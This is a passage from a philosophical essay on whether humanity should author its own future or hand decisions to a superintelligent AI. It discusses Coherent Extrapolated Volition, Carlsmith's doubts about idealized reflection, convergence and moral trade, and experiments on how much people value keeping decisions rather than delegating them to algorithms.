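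Yudkowsky wants people to go on thinking for themselves. He says they should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated volition for one, and that they have no obligation to agree with it. His reason is logical as well as moral, because the AI finds out what people would conclude by predicting how they would think about a question. If they had stopped thinking and only consulted the AI, it would predict only that they consult it, and there would be no answer to find.

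A human "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, may also have a veto at the start. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could abandon the project but not adjust the result to suit themselves. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome.

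A Last Judge could easily be too cautious. Even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to that. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks rejecting a future because it contained no glorious deaths in combat. Yudkowsky is sure that something about a good future would horrify people today, and he is uncertain whether a Last Judge is necessary.

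The veto also gives humans very little control over what happens, since a yes or no supplies only one bit of information. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try about three versions of the procedure, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). The rest of the outcome depends on what human minds are like, but nobody deliberately chooses it.

### Whether a computed decision is a decision

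Samantha Atkins, whose questions Yudkowsky answers at the end of the paper, objected that even a benevolent AI would be an alien "gift" from outside humanity, and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would give people breathing space to grow up. He admitted that it would be hard to say who was responsible for particular choices before direct voting. But because the programmers and donors were human and intended the AI to fix things, he called this humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level".

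This reply is fair if the AI only stops wars and cures diseases. People who build a dam have dealt with the flooding themselves, even though the dam holds back the water. But if having human builders were enough, every AI-run future would count as self-authorship, including one in which the AI ignored what everyone wanted. The reply also implies that a few programmers and donors authored the future, though Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no more influence than anyone else.

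A better defense is that CEV makes the future depend on what everybody values, since the AI would act differently if people valued different things. Suppose a government could predict a referendum perfectly, including the effects of the campaign, and enacted the result without holding the vote. Voters would get the law they would have chosen, for the reasons that would have persuaded them. That should satisfy anyone who cares only that laws reflect public opinion. But a person who wants the future to depend on human *choices* would have lost something, because nobody argued for the law or voted for it.

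Yudkowsky would like to know that his own choices played a role in the extrapolation because it would give him a sense of participation, though he doubts that CEV needs this to work.

CEV goes further than the canceled referendum because it predicts how improved versions of the voters would vote. It also doesn't require anyone to deliberate in simulation. Yudkowsky hopes to avoid simulating people in so much detail that the simulations are people too. The AI might instead estimate, with 99 percent confidence, that between 78 and 82 percent of extrapolated humanity would agree to something. If the simulations were people, they would do the deliberating instead of the people who had to live with the result.

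Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, distinguishes learning, which means getting more accurate beliefs, from "becoming", which means changing what one values and how one decides. AI can greatly speed up learning, but he argues that it cannot do the becoming for anyone. Suppose an AI simulates your future reflection and reports that you would come to value a particular crystalline structure above everything else. Hearing this would not make you value it, because reflection changes people's values by taking them through experiences and arguments.

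Torges thinks this is a problem even if there are moral facts, since people who learn them might not care enough to act on them. Handing the decision to an AI doesn't avoid the problem, because people would first have to choose between an AI that serves their present values, one that serves the values they would come to have, and one that follows the moral facts whether or not people like them.

He also considers an AI that tells you what you will choose. To be accurate, the prediction must stay true after you hear it. So either you would have made that choice anyway, and the prediction adds nothing to your reflection, or hearing it causes you to make that choice, and the AI has decided for you.

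This seems too strict. If a reliable friend tells you that you will regret a tattoo, you can still make your own decision against it without living through the regret, because you already care about avoiding regret. Torges is more convincing about values that you don't yet have any reason to care about, such as the crystal. He does allow AI a role in becoming, as a mentor or coach whose reports people can use in making their own choices. Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite approach. He wants an AI that will "shut up and help", because he worries that one that argued with people or showed them its reasoning would harm them.

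### Self-authorship as a condition on reflection

If extrapolated humanity would not want an AI to act on humanity's extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky says the AI should replace itself with something people do want, or shut down. This is not a paradox, just as a king can use his royal authority to abdicate because his subjects want a republic. But this remedy comes too late for people who object to a machine predicting them at all, since the AI has to predict them to discover the objection.

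Cases where people refuse but their extrapolated selves would agree are harder. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) rejects handing the writing of humanity's story to a machine and states, "I do not consent." An AI following CEV would treat this as evidence about what Zhou wants, but it could go ahead anyway if it were confident that a wiser Zhou and nearly everyone else would welcome the handoff. This resembles a surgeon operating on a patient who refused, on the grounds that the patient would have agreed after going to medical school.

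A patient's consent determines whether a surgeon may operate at all, so it isn't just another medical benefit to weigh against the others. Self-authorship could similarly be a condition on how people reflect, rather than one of the values they judge when reflecting. In that case, even if an AI correctly predicted that reflection would lead people to lose interest in governing themselves, humanity would not yet have given up self-government, because people would not have done the reflecting themselves.

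Critics can reply that this shields the wish from testing. If someone refuses to count any simulated result, no simulation can show them that their idealized self would disagree. A monarchist could use the same defense by insisting that only the king's own reflection can show whether there should be a king.

The wish is not completely protected, though, because real people can still give it up. If they deliberated for generations and then freely voted for a permanent handoff, they would have met the condition. Any procedure also has to start somewhere, but that doesn't make every starting point fair. CEV starts from human minds, and Yudkowsky concedes that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Digital minds might object to a reflection reserved for humans much as subjects might object to one reserved for the king.

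Yudkowsky has another reason not to make human control a fixed rule. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists programming a superintelligence who sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would not want them to write their present convictions into it, so he doesn't allow himself to write in his own. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong.

Requiring people to do the reflecting themselves also creates problems for the wish's defenders. If simulated results don't count against the wish, they can't count for it either, so defenders can no longer cite what fully informed people would want. Actual people will never know everything, so if only a much wiser mind would drop the wish, they might never reflect well enough to drop it.

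A weaker version of the position avoids most of these problems. It treats simulated reflection as evidence but requires actual people to agree before anyone acts on it. Suppose 95 percent of simulated people drop the wish after hearing a certain argument. Actual people should then hear the argument. If it doesn't persuade them, they have some reason to worry that they have missed something, but the AI still doesn't have permission to go ahead. This version requires giving people enough time to hear the argument and think about it.

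### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then put off irreversible choices, such as how to use the resources of space, while it worked out what was worth doing. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects estimates of how long this might take, from "centuries (or more)" to millions of years. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggested in 2018 that perhaps 10 billion people might debate for 10,000 years.

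Recent estimates of how long the reflection would take are much shorter. Bentham's Bulldog, who also favors something like a long reflection, writes in *For A Deep Reflection* that it needn't take so long once AIs can do enormous amounts of intellectual work. Torges has the impression that people in the field now seriously consider timelines of weeks or months. He thinks they have confused learning with becoming, which takes experience and practice and so happens on the timescale of a human life.

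Even the learning could be slower than it looks. An AI may discover something in a second, but people then have to understand it or take the AI's word for it. Torges expects people to take its word more and more often, because AIs will keep being right and people who defer quickly will have an advantage over those who don't. If so, people who began reflecting for themselves could end up handing the reflection over to AIs without anyone having decided to.

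Torges's argument also raises a question about the longest estimates. Ten thousand years is 400 generations at 25 years each, so unless people lived far longer than they do now, those who made the final choice would inherit most of the reflection from their ancestors. They would have better books to learn from but would still have to go through their own changes in values.

Keeping the options open for so long could require a great deal of power. Many small choices add up to changes that are impractical to reverse, and Hanson argues in an excerpt in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* that preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports a related criticism that making humanity safe would almost certainly involve irreversible decisions about global government, space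 settlement and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions people were supposed to discuss once they were safe.

So the long reflection might also need a guardian with the authority to stop people from settling matters too early. CEV would be one in its limited form, which handles emergencies and gives people time to think. People would then do the reflecting themselves, but only after an AI had decided which choices had to wait.

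### What has become of CEV

By 2026, CEV was more common as a way to talk about values than as a plan for building AI. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page last edited in April 2026, notes that people often use the term for what an idealized version of a person would want, without reference to AI. The posts it lists include "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad," from April 2026, and a December 2025 post that offers an alternative to CEV based on evolutionary psychology.

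Yudkowsky had lowered his expectations by then. Arbital recommends that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks instead of CEV, which it treats as something a project's members might agree on for their second. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky also accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one method of combining people's wishes, in which people bargain over the future and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree.

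Suppose that 1 percent of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and that the hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. Everyone else then expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from a failure to agree, so they would do better to give the 1 percent all the resources of the future in return for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator, and added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway.

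Zhou's November 2026 essay, which followed weeks of argument with Yudkowsky and a colleague, goes further and denies that anyone has a coherent extrapolated volition to hand over. Zhou regards each person as a coalition of competing wills, which bears on whether reflection has a single answer.

AI companies have not replaced CEV with a more definite plan. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that most of their leaders know people don't want AIs to take charge, but have no better solution. They talk about doing something democratic and hope to work out the rest with wiser AIs. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handoff is not to build superintelligence.

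## The view that idealized reflection gives no single answer

Zhou's claim that nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition is a blunt version of a doubt that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). If Carlsmith is right, asking whether the wish for self-authorship would survive reflection makes little sense until someone specifies the kind of reflection, and people's present values already influence that choice.

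Carlsmith criticizes idealizing subjectivism, a view he had more or less held himself. Like most full-information theories, it holds that a person's attitudes after ideal reflection make things valuable for that person, rather than revealing value that was already there. The choice of reflection process therefore partly determines what is valuable.

### Choosing a way to idealize

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot for its goals. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check the slot to confirm that the goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot. They have a tangle of desires, loyalties and habits of thought, which reflection is supposed to turn into settled values. We therefore can't identify the right kind of reflection by requiring it to preserve a person's values, because the purpose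 of reflection is to find out what those values are.

Brainwashing shouldn't count as reflection, but it is hard to say where it begins. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would probably consider the novel a trap before reading it and a revelation afterward. Distrusting any influence that could have persuaded people of anything would rule out a fiery orator, but it would also cast doubt on people's attachment to their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. Attachment to human self-government may often begin in much the same way.

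Full information, the standard that ideal adviser theories use, corrects mistakes about means, such as drinking bleach because you think it is water. But many of the conflicts that reflection is supposed to settle are between things a person values for their own sake, and someone can know every fact and still not know how to weigh them. The matched-outcomes case is an especially clear example, because people who disagree about it mostly disagree about how much it matters who decides.

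Improving a person in different ways could lead to different answers. Suppose we make one copy of a woman much more intelligent and give another copy two hundred years of living and working with many kinds of people. The intelligent copy may prefer simple theories, and a theory on which only welfare matters is simpler than one on which it also matters who decides. The experienced copy may have had kind relatives manage her affairs for a decade and come to care a great deal about being consulted. Or the intelligent copy might find a flaw in the simple theory, while the experienced copy, after two centuries of making decisions in groups, might prefer to leave them to a competent AI. CEV includes both kinds of improvement, so its programmers would have to decide how much of each to add.

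One could ask the woman which copy she trusts more, but Carlsmith objects that people are often as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. Asking her also lets her wishes about reflection override all her other wishes. If she values consistency, for example, she may have to give up a loyalty she cherishes in order to be consistent, although consistency is only one of the things she cares about. Asking her idealized self is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It also isn't enough that she would approve of a process after going through it, because successful brainwashing would pass that test.

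Even a self that everyone agreed was wiser might be impossible to understand. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. Galaxy Joe says this is "kind of like happiness" and warns that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become an alien. If galaxy Joe dismissed human self-government, his opinion would be just as hard to assess. Torges adds that an AI could simulate any number of wiser selves without telling a person which to trust.

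### The same two arguments in opposite orders

The order in which people learn things may also affect the views they end up with, as it often does in everyday life. Carlsmith describes someone who meets Suzy, a fan of the Stoics and of cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, and is soon reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians.

Suppose Marta has no settled opinion about the matched futures and will hear two arguments. The welfare argument is that a future can be better only if someone's life in it goes better, so it makes no difference who decides. In the daughter argument, loving parents choose their grown daughter's career, husband and home, and choose as well as she would have. The conclusion is that she has lost something even though her life goes no worse, and that humanity would lose the same thing if AI made its choices.

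Marta finds each argument equally convincing, say 6 out of 10. But once she accepts an argument, she adjusts her other opinions to fit it, which adds 2 points to its score. When two arguments conflict, she keeps the one with the higher score.

| | Welfare argument first | Daughter argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare argument | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 |
| Daughter argument | 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Marta's final attitude | She doesn't care who decides | She wants humans to decide |

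In the first case, Marta concludes that the daughter seemed worse off only because people naturally imagine her as resentful. In the second, she treats the daughter as a counterexample to the welfare argument. By the end, both versions of Marta have heard the same things, and each can explain where the other went wrong.

If the welfare argument had scored 9, it would have won in either order, by 11 to 6 or by 9 to 8. The order matters only when the difference in strength is smaller than the head start. An ideal reasoner might remove the head start, but Marta's two arguments would then be tied, and something else would have to decide between them.

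Going back may not be enough either. If Marta hears the daughter argument and then spends thirty years in local politics before hearing the welfare argument, the welfare argument might strike her as a 3. For the order not to matter, people would have to be able to reconsider old conclusions as if they were new, and find each argument just as convincing whatever they had heard and lived through before, and one side would have to be stronger than the other.

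Evidence in a trial can meet these conditions. If fingerprints multiply the odds of guilt by four and an alibi halves them, the odds end up doubled whichever the jury hears about first. The jury is trying to find out something that already happened, and a careful juror gives each piece of evidence the same weight whenever it arrives. Arguments about self-authorship might work the same way if there is a fact about its value and the arguments are evidence about that fact.

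### Whether people would converge

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to share an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, partly because these things help with almost any goal. Once technology has provided plenty of them, people will have to decide what they want them for. Autonomy is much less useful in the matched-outcomes case, so its popularity today is weak evidence that people would still wish for self-authorship in that case.

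Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. If two people leave the same spot in directions that differ by five degrees, they will be less than a meter apart after ten meters but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place, as the only lake in the area would if both needed water.

Moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants could serve the same purpose as the lake. If such truths exist, at least one version of Marta is probably mistaken, and a good way of reflecting is one that tends to correct her. But neither version would be mistaken if the truth about self-authorship is that people may reasonably care about it or not, just as they may reasonably prefer different careers.

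Torges also warns that people might discover the truth and not care enough to act on it. Forethought expects that the correct moral view, if there is one, would seem very weird to most people. If accepting a moral view automatically motivates people to act on it, they might avoid learning about one that would require them to give up too much. So a proof that self-authorship was worthless might not stop people from wanting it.

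If there are no such truths, people's values are less likely to seem alien to them, but there is also less reason to expect agreement. Someone could still hope that there is one objectively correct way to idealize a person. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this hope fits badly with the usual reason for being a subjectivist, suspicion of objective correctness in morality.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three possibilities: hardly anyone would converge with anyone else, humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens, or a large share of all of them would converge. They think the second, which many people believe, is less plausible than it looks, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same view. Anything strong enough to do so, such as a decisive argument, would probably persuade AIs too.

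One defense of self-authorship is that humans should decide because they will end up with human values and AIs won't. This defense is weaker if humans and AIs would all converge, since a reflective AI would then reach the same conclusions as reflective humans. It is also weaker if hardly anyone would converge, because other people would do most of the deciding, and their reflective values may be as foreign to you as an AI's. Anyone who still wants humans to decide in either case must care about who decides as well as which values prevail.

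### What the two sides could trade

People whose views don't converge may still be able to make a deal. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie stopping littering, and both think the world is better for it.

Suppose that after reflection 40 percent of people keep the wish for self-authorship and 60 percent drop it. In the matched-outcomes case, this needn't cause conflict. If the 60 percent are merely indifferent, humans can decide and nobody will mind. Any who find politics tiresome can leave it to those who enjoy it.

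There is a real conflict only if some people actively want something other than a future authored by humanity. Moorhouse (2026), in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, contrasts "humanity forever" views, which hold that a great future must have recognizably human values, with the "worthy successor" idea, which holds that it must be radically different from humanity today and perhaps belong to other beings. He thinks the two sides might be able to trade, but that their disagreement could be profound.

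Space is the easiest thing to divide. Suppose a supporter of human control gives 90 of 100 points to keeping the solar system under human control and 10 to everything beyond it, while a supporter of worthy successors gives 1 point to the solar system and 99 to the rest. If humans keep the solar system and the successors get the rest, the first supporter gets 90 points and the second gets 99. If they toss a coin for all of it, each can expect only 50. The compromise Bentham's Bulldog suggests could therefore please both of them, though not someone who wants humanity to set the course of the whole future.

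Views that look alike can be the hardest to reconcile. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but want to worship different gods. They have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Similarly, someone who wants a human parliament to govern all the galaxies and someone who wants an AI to govern them all may have little to trade with each other, but both could easily reach a deal with someone who cares only about Earth.

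The two sides could also share the same territory, with people choosing the goals and an AI carrying them out. Forethought calls something a "hybrid good" if it satisfies two views better than dividing the resources between them would, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. Sharing the territory this way would suit both people who want human choices to have consequences and people who want competent government, but not those who think the AI should be free to overrule foolish goals.

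Other choices are much harder to divide:

- **Building a superintelligence that could overrule everyone.** If one group builds it, the rest have to live with it.
- **Creating new kinds of minds.** Once they exist, they may have claims of their own and may come to outnumber humans, and nobody can decently undo the decision.
- **Enforcing the deal.** Forethought thinks superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would help people who don't trust each other. But the humans in the solar system would then depend on an AI to guard their border. Those who signed the treaty might regard this as their own choice, whereas their grandchildren would simply inherit it.

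Voting on these questions could leave the smaller side with nothing. Forethought warns that a majority might ban things it has little use for even if a minority values them highly. The 60 percent might vote for a handoff everywhere just to avoid running two systems. One side could also threaten to spoil something the other side cares about unless it receives resources. The more people care about self-authorship, the more someone could extort from them by threatening to take it away.

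The compromise world that Bentham's Bulldog describes, in which AIs give each view influence in proportion to its support after reflection, would not settle the matter either. Even if the view that humans should decide received 40 percent of the influence, an AI would exercise that influence, so humans would still not be deciding.

### Choosing which reflection to trust

Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that different ways of reflecting may agree about some things. For example, few of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Whether humanity should author its own future is also a much simpler question than those that lead Moorhouse and MacAskill to doubt convergence. They point out that two committed utilitarians could disagree about which of countless possible experiences are best. The same two utilitarians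 could easily agree on whether humans should be in charge.

Idealized selves might agree on some questions, but thoughtful people already disagree about self-authorship. Even if their idealized selves all favored human control, that might not show that they valued it for its own sake. Whether they wanted dancing lights, great cathedrals or endless puppies, they would all want enough power to get them, and might favor human control for that reason.

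Another reply is that a person can decide which reflection to trust. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is not much smarter than he is. He trusts this ghost partly because it is ordinary. If it built a civilization of ghosts that grew steadily stranger, he would still wish them well but become less inclined to take their advice. A friend was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self.

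A reader of Carlsmith's essay disputed the argument that it is always safer to defer to reflection, since you learn something if the different methods agree and lose nothing if they don't. The reader thought this was true only of people whose values are still unsettled. Someone already confident that humanity should decide its own future could give up something precious for the result of a fairly arbitrary procedure. That is a reason for caution, but the same reasoning would let a confident bigot avoid reflecting at all.

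If people have to choose which reflection to trust, they partly author their own values. But they can do this in both of the matched futures. A woman could spend years deciding what kind of person to be while an AI decided what to do with the galaxies. She could also choose a way of reflecting that removed her wish for humans to decide. The wish is therefore avoidable, although a defender of self-authorship might argue otherwise because even someone who hands every decision to an AI has first chosen to do so. A choice also isn't valuable just because someone has to make it, as with choosing an insurance policy.

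Carlsmith's argument is more useful against the idea that an AI could take over and merely carry out humanity's considered wishes. If different ways of reflecting lead to different wishes, somebody has to pick a way of reflecting. An AI that picked would itself be making one of the largest decisions about the future, however faithfully it followed the result. People who want humans to make the large decisions therefore have a reason to insist that humans make this one, but the argument gives people who don't mind who decides no reason to object to the AI picking.

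Even if humans chose the method, most of them might have no part in the choice. A generation that made a permanent choice would be deciding for everyone born later. Later generations could share in the authorship only if they could choose again.

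## Whether the wish is only distrust of AI

People may want humans to decide the future only because they don't trust AI to do it. They may expect AI to make mistakes, to pursue goals its developers never intended (which researchers call misalignment), or to serve the company that owns it. If so, their wish for self-authorship is purely instrumental and would fade once they had good reason to trust AI. They would not have this wish in the matched-outcomes case, where the AI is assumed to be trustworthy.

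### What would tell distrust from a terminal wish

Someone might want to keep a decision away from an AI because they expect the AI to get worse results, because they value keeping the decision for reasons unrelated to the results, or both. According to the distrust hypothesis, people have only the first reason. If so, they would hand over the decision on learning that the AI decides better than they do. Someone who knowingly accepted worse results to keep the decision would have a reason besides distrust.

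In practice, people may not believe what an experimenter tells them about an AI, so an estimate of *v* can include some distrust. It therefore helps to know how reluctant they are to hand the decision to another human who would make it as well as the AI would. If they are equally reluctant in both cases, their reluctance has little to do with AI.

### Paying to keep a decision

Economists had measured something like *v* before anyone applied the question to superintelligence. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Given their own beliefs about who was likelier to be right, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant would give up 8 to 15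 percent of expected earnings to keep control. Distrust of AI cannot explain this, because the partner was human.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, came closer to matching outcomes. They found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each participant then priced the two gambles that these options amounted to, with no decision attached. If the participant priced the gamble from delegating higher, the difference is what they had been giving up to keep the right to decide. The large majority of participants valued that right beyond its practical benefits.

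In *The intrinsic value of choice* (2017), Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot tested delegation to machines. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two shapes, one of which was worth £10. No rule connected the shapes to the prizes, so a participant's own choice was worth £5 on average. Before each choice, participants could delegate it to a computer algorithm, whose success rate and fee they could see. Delegating would have paid better half the time, but participants delegated only 29 percent of the time. They kept 47 percent of the choices they should have delegated, and delegated only 5 percent of those they should have kept.

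On average, participants were indifferent between choosing and delegating when the algorithm was worth £8.15. An algorithm that was right 90 percent of the time and charged £1 when it was right would be worth 0.9 × £9 = £8.10, so the average participant would have been about equally happy to guess. Overconfidence explained part of this, since participants thought they were right 57 percent of the time. After allowing for overconfidence, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found a premium of £2.50 for control. When participants were trying to avoid a £10 loss, the premium was £3.53.

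Participants never saw how the algorithms performed, so some may have doubted the advertised success rates. But participants estimated that choosing for themselves was worth about £5.67. To value the algorithm in the example no more highly, they would have to think it was right only 63 percent of the time (0.63 × £9 = £5.67), rather than the 90 percent the experimenters had told them.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also think that participants knew what they were giving up to keep control, because they estimated quite accurately how often they had delegated when they should. This is less convincing, because a participant could know that about a quarter of their decisions about delegating were mistakes without realizing that nearly all the mistakes were in the same direction.

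Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that the premium varied with the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether people faced gains or losses. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, found in experiments that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but not with losses.

These experiments count against the view that people want control only for its results, but the amounts people give up for it are modest. Someone who gives up 15 percent of their earnings for control values it at 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.18 times what they keep. On Bentham's Bulldog's guesses about the future, human control would beat even the compromise world only if self-authorship were worth at least 9 times everything else, which is about 50 times that ratio. Bets of a few pounds may be weak evidence of what people would sacrifice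 for a say in humanity's future, but they don't suggest that the wish would usually outweigh a large difference in results.

### A little control over the algorithm

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even when it is more accurate than they are. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people were happy to use an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. After that, many chose human forecasts instead, even when they recognized that the algorithm did better on average. This looks like distrust, and it is unreasonable because people forgave humans for larger mistakes.

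Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, then found an easy way to reduce this aversion, which is to let people adjust the algorithm's forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32 percent of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged and 76 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

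In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose it. On average, those who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by less than the limit, for example by 1.33 percentiles when they were allowed 2.

An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model whose average error is 17.5 percentiles. If people had refused the fixed model only because they expected it to be wrong, being allowed such a small adjustment should not have led so many of them to accept it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the effect was not specific to machines.

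But this is only partly good news for defenders of self-authorship. Participants had to type out the rule before choosing, so they knew how little control they would have, and most accepted it. If people feel the same way about the future, they might be content with an AI that made nearly all the decisions and let a human parliament adjust the details. People would then take part in the process without deciding the main course of the future.

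*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated the earlier experiment and tested an alternative explanation, that people avoid algorithms because they can't see how they work. The 280 participants predicted demand for rental bikes. Letting them adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who used it from 51 to 74 percent, an effect similar to the earlier one. Charts showing how the model reached its forecasts made little difference, with 64 percent choosing the model when they saw the charts and 60 percent when they didn't. The sample was too small to detect a slight effect, and some participants may have ignored the charts.

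### Experiments with current AI

The bike model was a simple statistical one, but *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In its bargaining game, 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each person played once with an Advisor that suggested moves, once with a Coach that commented on the person's own moves, and once with a Delegate that could move for them. Afterwards, 44 percent said they would choose the Advisor if they played again, 19 percent the Delegate, 15 percent the Coach, and 21 percent no AI.

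The reasons participants gave support both explanations. One liked the Advisor because "I still have full control", while another rejected all three because "I don't trust AI bots". A third preferred that someone else decide. People who trusted AI more before the game also used it more, but the correlation was only about 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for roughly 6 percent of the variation in use (0.25² ≈ 0.06). The true share may be larger, because a short questionnaire is a crude measure of trust.

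Zhu and colleagues describe people as preferring the Advisor although groups did best with the Delegate. The Delegate's advantage was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is unclear whether people who preferred the Advisor gave anything up. Many also made little use of their control. When people asked the Advisor for an offer, they submitted its suggestion unchanged 71 percent of the time.

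*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about tasks they might give to AI agents. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, and people who feared losing personal fulfillment wanted less. Each association remained after the researchers adjusted for the other, as one would expect if distrust were only part of the explanation. Participants often wanted the AI to do most of the work while a human kept the final say. But the situations were imagined, and nobody had to pay for the human's involvement.

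Rejecting good advice is weaker evidence. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, an April 2026 comparison of cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, participants identified aircraft with an algorithm's help. In both groups, about 45 percent rejected correct advice. They didn't know it was correct, so they may have been trying to get the right answer, with no interest in control for its own sake.

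### Machines that make moral decisions

In all these experiments, people decided whether to give up some of their own control. A person who wants humanity to author its future also cares about decisions that other humans will make. Bigman and Gray (2018) asked about such decisions in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*.

In one of their experiments, 459 people read about a missile strike on a terrorist in a crowded suburb. Either a colonel or a computer system called CompNet ordered the strike. In half the stories the missile killed four children and missed the terrorist, and in the other half it killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for the colonel or CompNet to make the decision. The colonel averaged 3.53 and CompNet 1.90. Both scored higher when the strike succeeded, but the gap between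 them did not shrink significantly.

This resembles the matched-outcomes case, because the human and the machine did the same thing with the same result. But a good result doesn't prove that a decision-maker was reliable. A drunk driver who gets home safely still shouldn't have been driving, and participants may have thought that CompNet was lucky. Describing CompNet as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" probably also made participants view it less favorably, although Bigman and Gray found a similar gap for the failed strike when they left that phrase out.

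Their other results suggest that distrust was part of the reason. Participants objected less when the machine only gave advice or when the experimenters made its superior expertise especially obvious. Much of the aversion was associated with a belief that machines cannot think or feel properly. People who object for that reason might not object to a superintelligence they believed had a mind. However, making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion.

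Distrust may also concern a machine's values more than its competence. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, by Myers and Everett, reports four experiments with 2,604 people. Participants expected artificial moral advisers to give more weight to total benefits than human advisers do, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Proof that an AI was excellent at maximizing total benefits would hardly reassure them, because they would need evidence that it shared their values or a reason to change those values.

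### From personal control to humanity's future

The laboratory evidence for a positive *v* mostly concerns people's control over their own earnings. People keep that control in both of the matched futures, so this evidence bears least on the disputed part of the wish. *Don't patronize me!* explains many of these findings by a "preference for authorship", but a person makes a £10 choice alone and would share authorship of humanity's future with billions of others.

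For nearly everyone, human control means that other people decide. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often relied more on advice from an algorithm than from another person, although this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Someone who trusts an algorithm more than a stranger, but less than themselves, might keep control of their own savings and still welcome an AI replacing the legislature. Bigman and Gray's participants, however, preferred a colonel they would never meet to a machine. Whether people want humans in general to decide may therefore depend on whether they see the decision as a forecast or a moral choice.

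In laboratory work, teams that decide smoothly value the right to decide much less than individuals do, while teams with internal conflicts value it very highly. Humanity does not decide smoothly, so it might want to keep that right. But the members of a divided team may mainly want to stop their rivals from winning, in which case an AI that treated all sides fairly could satisfy them.

People can also lose collective control when each of them keeps individual control. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that if users treat AI advice as neutral, the values of a few developers could gradually spread through a whole population. Nobody would have chosen society's direction, even if every user remained free to reject the advice. So someone who felt fully in control in all these experiments could still lack the kind of self-authorship at issue here.

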